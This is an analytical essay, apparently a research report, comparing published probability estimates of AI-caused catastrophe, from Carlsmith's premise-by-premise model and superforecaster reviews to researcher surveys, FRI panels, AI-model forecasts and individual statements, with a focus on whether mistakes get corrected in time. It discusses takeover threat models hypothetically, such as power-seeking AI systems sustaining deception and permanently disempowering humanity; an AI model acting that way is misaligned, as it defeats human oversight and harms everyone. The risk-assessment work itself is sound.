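The chapter on correction is mainly relevant to the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith gives this premise only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. He thinks people might still recover after that much damage, though the situation would look dire.

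Suppose people couldn't correct anything by then, and raise disempowerment to 95 percent. The total becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 12.2%

Losing correction at this one step more than doubles the risk but leaves it far below 90 percent. Even if disempowerment were certain once the four earlier premises held, the total would be only 12.8 percent, because those premises have just a 13.5 percent chance of all being true.

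Correction also affects the premise about large failures. Carlsmith doubts that premise partly because he expects a good number of warnings before AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and people would have to respond badly to all of them for the damage to get that high. If large failures are also 95 percent likely, the total rises to 17.8 percent. It cannot go above 20.8 percent unless the probability of one of the first three premises rises.

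Feasibility and incentives concern whether people will build these systems, and have little to do with correction. If we assume both, the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent with Carlsmith's other figures. It rises to 34 percent if we also change his figures for large failures and disempowerment to 95 percent each.

The estimate for alignment difficulty then limits the total most. Raising it from 40 to 95 percent brings the total to 81 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty therefore depends on alignment being difficult as well as on the absence of correction.

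Setting the probability of disempowerment at 95 percent may overstate the effect of losing correction. A system could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be unable to go further, even if nobody stopped it.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own overall probabilities of catastrophe, ranging from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Soares. The median was just under 3 percent.

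Two reviewers reached overall estimates of 2 percent for almost opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but thought that large failures and disempowerment were likely if the earlier steps held. An anonymous reviewer gave the systems a 90 percent chance of being feasible, but put the chance of large failures at 10 percent because they expected warnings and feedback to prevent most of them. If a large failure did occur, this reviewer thought there was a 90 percent chance that humanity would permanently lose power.

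Their estimates are sensitive to very different evidence. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's total would rise to about 17 percent and the anonymous reviewer's to only 2.5 percent. If people turned out to ignore warnings, making large failures 95 percent likely, the reviewer's total would rise to about 22 percent, while Wallace's would barely change because he already gave large failures that probability.

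Other reviewers disagreed about how easy correction would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose total was 0.5 percent, thought it would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He expected cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems to make it easier. Kokotajlo, whose total was 65 percent, argued that a lot of optimism depends on getting suitable warnings, and that there are many ways not to get them.

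Soares doubted people would respond well even if the warnings came. He also thought only systems within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage and still be weak enough for people to correct. If he is right, the trillion-dollar failure that Carlsmith treats as a separate step might come too late to serve as a warning.

### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

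The participants included at least ten superforecasters classed as AI experts and at least eight classed as non-experts. They first answered a survey separately. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could add theirs. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

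| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Large failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have strong incentives to build systems that are hard to align. The first three premises have a 42 percent chance of all being true on the superforecasters' figures, compared with 21 percent on Carlsmith's. But the superforecasters were much more optimistic about what would happen next. They thought large failures were unlikely, and that people would almost always keep or regain control after one.

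The superforecasters' figures imply a surprisingly high risk if correction is absent. Suppose we raise the probabilities of large failures and of disempowerment to 95 percent each and leave out the last premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a matter of ethics. The chance that humanity permanently loses power is then about 38 percent on the superforecasters' figures and 19 percent on Carlsmith's. The superforecasters' overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's, but their estimate for a world without correction could be twice his.

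This calculation is rough. Some superforecasters may have given low figures because they expected AI to have limited abilities, and those limits would still apply if people failed to respond. But the calculation shows that a low total doesn't require confidence that AI will be easy to align.

In an additional question, the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The definitions of AGI and APS systems differ, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap.

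The results changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat. The arguments he had read hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions. But he accepted that if a high number from them would have made him more worried, a low one should make him less worried.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith identified two ways it could affect his total. People may estimate a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true, and they may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain.

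For example, suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at dealing with AI. Competent governments have a 10 percent chance of allowing a large failure and, if one happens, a 10 percent chance of not recovering from it. For incompetent governments, both figures are 90 percent. Averaged over both kinds of government, each step has a 50 percent chance. A large failure would be strong evidence that the governments are incompetent, so the chance of not recovering after one is 82 percent. The total is therefore 41 percent, and a forecaster who carelessly multiplied the two averages would get only 25 percent.

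The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who never gives a step more than 80 percent can give a ten-step argument at most 11 percent, but could give the same argument in three steps up to 51 percent.

As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is weak evidence against the bias, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the two versions consistent. He also points out that some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and that the number of things that have to happen may be harder to see in a shorter argument.

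Soares thinks survival is the outcome that depends on many conditions. In an invented example, researchers might have to find an alignment method that works, the leading company might have to adopt it, its rivals might have to do the same, and governments might have to stop anyone who refused. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 41 percent. The same reluctance to give extreme numbers that made the risk look smaller in Carlsmith's calculation makes it look larger in this one.

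The right structure depends on how failures combine. Soares's list works if a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, and Carlsmith's works if catastrophe needs every premise to be true. A forecaster who gets 5 percent from one and 59 percent from the other has contradicted themselves and has to revise some of the steps.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters about this bias, specifically whether multiplying their answers gave a result very different from their direct estimate, and in which direction. The group's overall estimate of 1 percent is five times the product of its medians, a difference in the direction the fallacy predicts.

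But multiplying medians can itself be misleading. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions, and give 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 90 and 90 percent. The median for each question is 90 percent, so the medians multiply to 81 percent, although two of the three forecasters would put the chance of both events at 9 percent. An effect like this could explain part of the superforecasters' fivefold gap. Even if the fallacy explained the whole gap, their direct estimate would still be only 1 percent.

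### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Their model has four layers:

- technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
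- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it.

Humanity survives if any one of these layers works. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by estimating the chance that each layer fails if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplying those chances. If the chance is 50 percent for each of the four layers, the risk is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent.

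Correction enters this model in two places. Oversight depends on people noticing a dangerous system and shutting it down, and a ban might depend on people learning from earlier accidents. In the 50 percent example, if oversight is certain to fail, the risk doubles to 12.5 percent. If the ban is also certain to fail because people don't learn from accidents, it doubles again to 25 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. But 68 percent confidence in each of the four layers is enough to bring the risk down to 1 percent, so the arithmetic alone doesn't support their claim. It is harder to keep that confidence once the earlier layers have failed. For instance, a race between countries could prevent a ban and also lead companies to spend less on alignment and oversight, so someone who learned that the ban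 had failed should trust the other layers less.

Their time frame also makes the layers harder to rely on. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, but they consider a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 4 percent chance of failing by 2070 and a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. They argue that safeguards must become more reliable as systems become more powerful, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

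They describe the approach as shifting the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. But the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, because it multiplies the chances that each layer fails. A forecaster who is reluctant to call any failure nearly certain will therefore get a low probability of catastrophe here too. Soares could also object that survival may need several layers to work together.

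### How 18.7 percent became 1.6 percent

Carlsmith multiplied his own estimates, while Alex Bates, a health economist, wanted to know what happens when people disagree widely about every step. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, Bates surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises, but set no deadline and assumed that someone had invented AGI. They also separated AI systems that get out of control from systems that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

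The average answers multiplied to 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for the first step, another random answer for the second and so on, and multiplied them. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which became the headline figure. (A geometric mean multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root.)

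Bates explains that the figure is low because high and low answers don't cancel out when people multiply probabilities. Four steps of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give 1.3 percent. Adding a sixth step that is certain doesn't raise the result, because it only multiplies it by 100 percent.

This explains why so many of the simulated risks are small, but not why the headline estimate fell so much. The simulation picks each answer independently, so the ordinary average of its results should be close to the product of the average answers, or roughly 18.7 percent. The headline estimate is much lower because it is a geometric mean, which gives very small numbers far more influence.

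Suppose two bags each hold 1,000 balls, with one red ball in the first and 500 in the second. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag and then draws a ball. The chance that it is red is about 25 percent, the ordinary average of the chances for the two bags. The geometric mean is only 2.2 percent, which is far too low. In the same way, if each simulated result is a level of risk that people might face, the overall chance of catastrophe is much closer to 18.7 percent than to 1.6 percent.

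Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6 percent gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the spread of results. On this reading, the risk is probably below 3 percent but has a small chance of being extremely high. This spread could affect what people do, because it makes finding out which situation they are in more valuable, but it doesn't make the average risk 1.6 percent.

Bates acknowledges another weakness in the simulation. It picks answers independently, which treats the steps as unrelated. But if alignment turns out to be easy, people may also find it easier to contain a system that goes wrong. Respondents who estimated the whole risk directly gave 23.2 percent on average, somewhat more than the product of the average answers. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the difference, and so could a tendency for the same people to give high answers at every step.

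The respondents' views on correction had a large effect on their totals. On average, they gave a 57 percent chance that an AI system able to do a lot of damage would disempower humanity. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave 76 percent. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives a total of 29.6 percent for these 14, compared with 18.7 percent for all respondents. Changing only the disempowerment answer to 76 percent would raise the full group's total to about 25 percent, which is just over half the difference. Bates therefore overstates the effect of this step by attributing almost all of the difference to it. Still, it was one of the two questions that best separated low-risk simulations from high-risk ones, so Bates recommends spending less effort on predicting when AGI will arrive and more on questions such as whether people could contain a misaligned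 system.

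## How are groups asked for estimates, and what numbers do they give?

Carlsmith and Bates calculated their totals from separate steps. Most studies of larger groups ask people for the total directly, and the groups' typical answers range from a fraction of 1 percent to 25 percent or more. The groups disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions, and the organisers chose participants in different ways.

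Researchers use four main methods. In a one-off survey, hundreds or thousands of people answer once, on their own. In a forecasting tournament, fewer people spend months discussing the questions in teams and revising their answers. In a repeated panel, the same people answer new questions every month or so. The newest method combines forecasts from several AI models instead of asking people.

### Surveys of AI researchers

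AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question, which set no time frame, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

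AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the same question. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

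Only one in ten invited researchers replied, so the result depends on who chose to answer. Suppose 30 percent of researchers are worried about extinction, and they are twice as likely as the others to reply. Worried researchers would then send about 46 percent of the replies. They could also be less likely to reply, if they are busier or more tired of the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues took steps to measure and reduce this kind of bias, but nobody knows what those who didn't reply would have said.

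Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. These staff know the newest systems best, but they also have money and careers at stake.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. One version had the general wording above. Another was about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10 percent, twice as high. The two medians make little sense together as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, and the narrower event cannot be more likely than the wider one. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves.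 Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

A third version added a 100-year deadline. The median estimate was 5 percent with or without the deadline, and the mean was only slightly lower with it, at 14.4 percent rather than 16.2. Either the researchers expected nearly all the risk to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the date.

Wording matters just as much for forecasts of AI progress. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are 56 years apart.

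The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast rare disasters, found a far larger effect among members of the public. When it asked them how likely humanity was to go extinct from any cause by 2100, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. But people whose answers can fall by a factor of more than a million when the question is presented differently probably had no definite probability in mind.

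Estimates also depend on how large a harm has to be to count as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's results. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed, for example, more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of such a harm within five years. FRI's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 times as high as a million deaths, so these figures are consistent with a risk below 1 percent of a catastrophe that large.

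### Surveys of people who already worry

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

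The question combined extinction with disempowerment and covered every cause, including nuclear war, so these figures are not estimates of AI extinction risk. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 percent. They saw a significant chance of disempowerment but thought it might not make the future bad.

The organisers had also invited people who work on these dangers, and people who think extinction very unlikely seldom choose that work. Critics added that those invited came mainly from one intellectual circle within the field. The survey still shows how much people in that circle disagree about the risk, and that the disagreement doesn't come mainly from different views of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounts for about 6 percent of the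 variation in their answers.

An even more self-selected group gave even higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard University before they heard a discussion of the subject. The median answer was in the band from 40 to 60 percent. The organisers adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey but added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, so self-selection explains only part of the difference.

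### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more considered answers. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, describes four stages in which participants worked with teams of other forecasters to refine their own forecasts and explanations. FRI supplied background information and earlier estimates, asked each team to write up its main arguments, and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Participants made their last revisions a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are a historical baseline and don't show how the same people see AI now.

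The tournament counted AI as causing a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. For catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent and the AI experts' was 12 percent. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent. The two groups differed by a larger factor for earlier dates, with the experts' median for extinction about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030.

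Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. FRI had put them in teams together and offered money for persuading others, but very few people changed their minds.

The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, almost twice their estimate for AI. But when FRI asked them and the experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, both groups gave AI the largest share.

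### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments usually reward whoever comes closest to the result. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. Even for less extreme events, few people would take part in 2022 for a reward in 2100.

For questions about dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other people will answer. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. If the superforecasters' median for some risk was 0.4 percent, a participant who had predicted a median of 0.5 percent would score better than one who had predicted 3 percent, whatever either of them believed about the risk.

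Asking participants to predict another group's estimate can produce good forecasts if the people in that group are careful and have the same evidence. Participants then have to work out what a careful person would conclude from that evidence, which is close to estimating the risk itself. They also have a reason to learn the arguments of people they disagree with.

But the reward is still for predicting opinions, so the highest score goes to whoever best predicts what others will say, even if everyone shares the same mistake. An expert who thinks the risk is 20 percent can collect the reward by correctly predicting that the superforecasters will say 0.4 percent, and still believe 20 percent.

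In the tournament, participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24 percent, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts.

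This would be a strong reason to prefer the low estimates if people with good reciprocal scores were also more accurate about the distant future. Hadshar reports evidence that the scores are linked to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody can yet test the link on long-range ones. Superforecasters and experts also predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community that has discussed forecasts for years, so they may have done well simply because they knew what their friends thought. The group of best-scoring AI experts had only five members.

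### Why medians and means differ so much

A median is the middle answer, so it stays the same if the highest or lowest answers become more extreme, while a mean shifts when any answer changes. If nine forecasters put a risk at 1 percent and a tenth puts it at 90 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 9.9 percent.

The tournament's answers varied far more than this. The highest superforecaster estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Among superforecasters and experts who gave a figure above zero, one in twenty gave at least 37 percent. Even if the rest of that group had answered zero, those answers would bring its mean to at least 1.85 percent, nearly five times the superforecasters' median.

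A group's mean estimate is much more sensitive to differences among high answers than among very low ones. If a sceptic says one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but if a worried participant says 50 percent instead of 5, it rises a lot.

The median better describes what a typical participant thinks. But if every participant is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct estimate of the risk, for the same reason that the ordinary average gave the right answer for the two bags of balls. Someone who trusts the participants in the middle more than those at the extremes has a reason to prefer the median. FRI reports medians, and its headline figures would be higher if it reported means.

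Medians can also exaggerate a change, because people tend to give round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Between 2023 and 2024 the median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose by only about 2 points. Portfolio reports that across all three versions of the question in the latest round, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. If two in every hundred had said 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10.

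### The expert panel and its two speeds of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answered questions about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

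The experts also gave separate estimates assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians.

| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
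|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030.

These figures fit together reasonably well. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier announcement of the panel's results, says that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. Rapid progress contributes 1.15 points (0.23 × 5) to the total risk of 2 percent by 2050, and slow progress contributes 0.28 points (0.28 × 1). The risk in the middle case must be about 1.2 percent to account for the rest. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians from different dates. A commenter under the announcement also thought that FRI had misreported the answers about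 the three speeds.

The panel's answers suggest how these experts would respond to evidence that AI research is speeding up. They answered before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's study of Anthropic. If they now raised the chance of rapid progress from 23 to 60 percent, lowered slow progress to 10 percent and left 30 percent for the middle scenario, their total for 2050 would rise from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, it would only reach 5 percent. To match worried researchers' estimates, they would also have to change their minds about what happens after AI becomes that capable.

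The same experts gave a median probability of 62 percent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public gave 35 percent. So most of the experts and superforecasters think such an event is more likely than not, but very few expect one that kills a tenth of humanity.

### AI models as forecasters

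In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four of the most capable AI models, initially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline forecast is the median of the four. On 10 September the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice those of the human experts.

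For 2050, Opus 5 forecast 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra forecast 7.5 percent. FRI updates the forecasts regularly, which may explain why Harford reported the 2050 figure as below 5 percent.

FRI can ask models about many more outcomes and dates than it could ask people, who get tired. It also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first forecasts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. It then estimates the risks assuming the score will be at the 75th percentile of its forecast, which leaves a one-in-four chance of a higher score. On that assumption, the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent, a factor of 1.42.

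FRI takes the models seriously because one of them had matched superforecasters on FRI's own forecasting test in July 2026. The questions on such a test resolve soon enough to be scored, unlike those about 2100.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, five times each, without web access. The results were suspiciously uniform. The median was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with a range of 0 to 70 percent for the same share of human researchers in 2023.

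Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and their training data probably included published estimates. If 241 people repeated a number from the same newspaper article, they would not count as 241 independent witnesses. The same problem affects AIRO, whose models may also have learned what people usually say about AI risk. Four forecasts from models that share training data are weaker evidence than four from people who reached their views separately.

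Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition of published numbers. The typical risk estimate rose with the model's price, from 7.0 percent at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2 percent at $16, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. When models spent longer reasoning, their estimates stayed roughly the same but the range around them widened, mostly upwards. Neither result shows that the estimates reflect real information about the models' own dangers, since the expensive models may just have learned a different set of published numbers.

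### What individuals have said

Public discussion in September 2026 was mainly about estimates from individuals. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's concern and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent over the same period was not unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

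The Forecasting Research Institute, paraphrasing a 2025 report, says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent. His figure may have been for a broader set of outcomes than extinction.

Other researchers gave higher estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with current and former staff of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared the risk to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent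 if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Palisade admits that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mostly people who had views they wanted to share. Any collection of public statements is also unrepresentative, because journalists report a researcher who says 50 percent, while many sceptics refuse to give a number.

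Even so, selection cannot explain the disagreement between particular people and groups. Hubinger's figure conflicts with both the expert panel's and AIRO's. The median expert on the panel puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at only 2 percent, or 5 percent if AI progress is rapid.

The table compares the main estimates. Group figures are medians unless noted otherwise, and "disempowerment" means a loss of power as permanent and severe as extinction.

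| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes a catastrophe | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes a catastrophe | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% |
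| Experts on FRI's panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Four AI models in AIRO, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | none | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | none | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
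| Kauk's 241 AI models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | none | 10% (mean 10.2%) |
| Audience at Harvard, 2026 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added | none reported | 40–60% (mean 50.5%) |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| 272 experts in the Delphi study | one kind of AI risk kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion | five years | at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds |
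| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | a decade | above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Amodei, as paraphrased by FRI | human extinction | next few decades | 25% |
| Nanda | human extinction | none reported | at least 10% |
| Irving | human extinction | none reported | about 50% |
| Williams, as reported | human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | three years | 70% |

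The AI experts in the tournament put catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and the experts on the panel put it at 5 percent four years later. The panel includes economists and other specialists as well as people who study AI, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### Was anyone asked about the absence of correction?

None of these groups estimated P(C|N), the chance of catastrophe if timely correction is absent. Several answered questions that come close.

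Researchers who answer the AI Impacts question about "human inability to control" AI are estimating the chance that people cannot control AI and that this leads to extinction or disempowerment. The risk they see if people cannot control AI also depends on how likely they think that inability is. A researcher who answers 10 percent must put that risk at 50 percent if they think there is a 20 percent chance that people will be unable to control AI, but at only 12.5 percent if they think the chance is 80 percent. AI Impacts' published medians don't show which of these a typical researcher believes.

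After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3 percent and the experts 7 percent. But the assumption still covers both futures in which AI development gets plenty of correction and futures in which it gets none.

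The Harvard audience's "unimpeded" progress and Williams's world without regulation or a slowdown both exclude some ways of correcting mistakes, but a company in either world could still test its own models and fix the problems it found. The Delphi experts also judged the risks assuming that people took practical measures against them. Only five kinds of risk then stayed above 10 percent, down from 18 at or above that level. The difference is an estimate of what precautions achieve, but it covers harms much smaller than a catastrophe, and the precautions include preventing errors as well as correcting them.

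Some researchers have given opinions about correction without giving a probability of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 35 percent agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.29 and the academics 2.93. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and few of the respondents were safety researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 30.4 percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Someone can find an event very plausible and still think it unlikely, so these answers cannot be turned into a probability.

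FRI's panel also forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance. Such a restriction would be an act of correction, so the forecast is relevant to P(N), but a government could block one dangerous system and miss the next.

The panel's rapid-progress scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, not whether people can still find and repair its faults. In their explanations, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But AI could reach that level through a series of small steps, with good monitoring at each one, and it might shorten correction time by helping engineers trace errors. Correction could also fail under slow progress, as the case of leaded petrol suggests.

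To see how much this matters, write R for rapid progress. The experts' 5 percent by 2050 is then an average of two cases:

P(C|R) = P(C|R and N)P(N|R) + P(C|R and not N)(1 − P(N|R))

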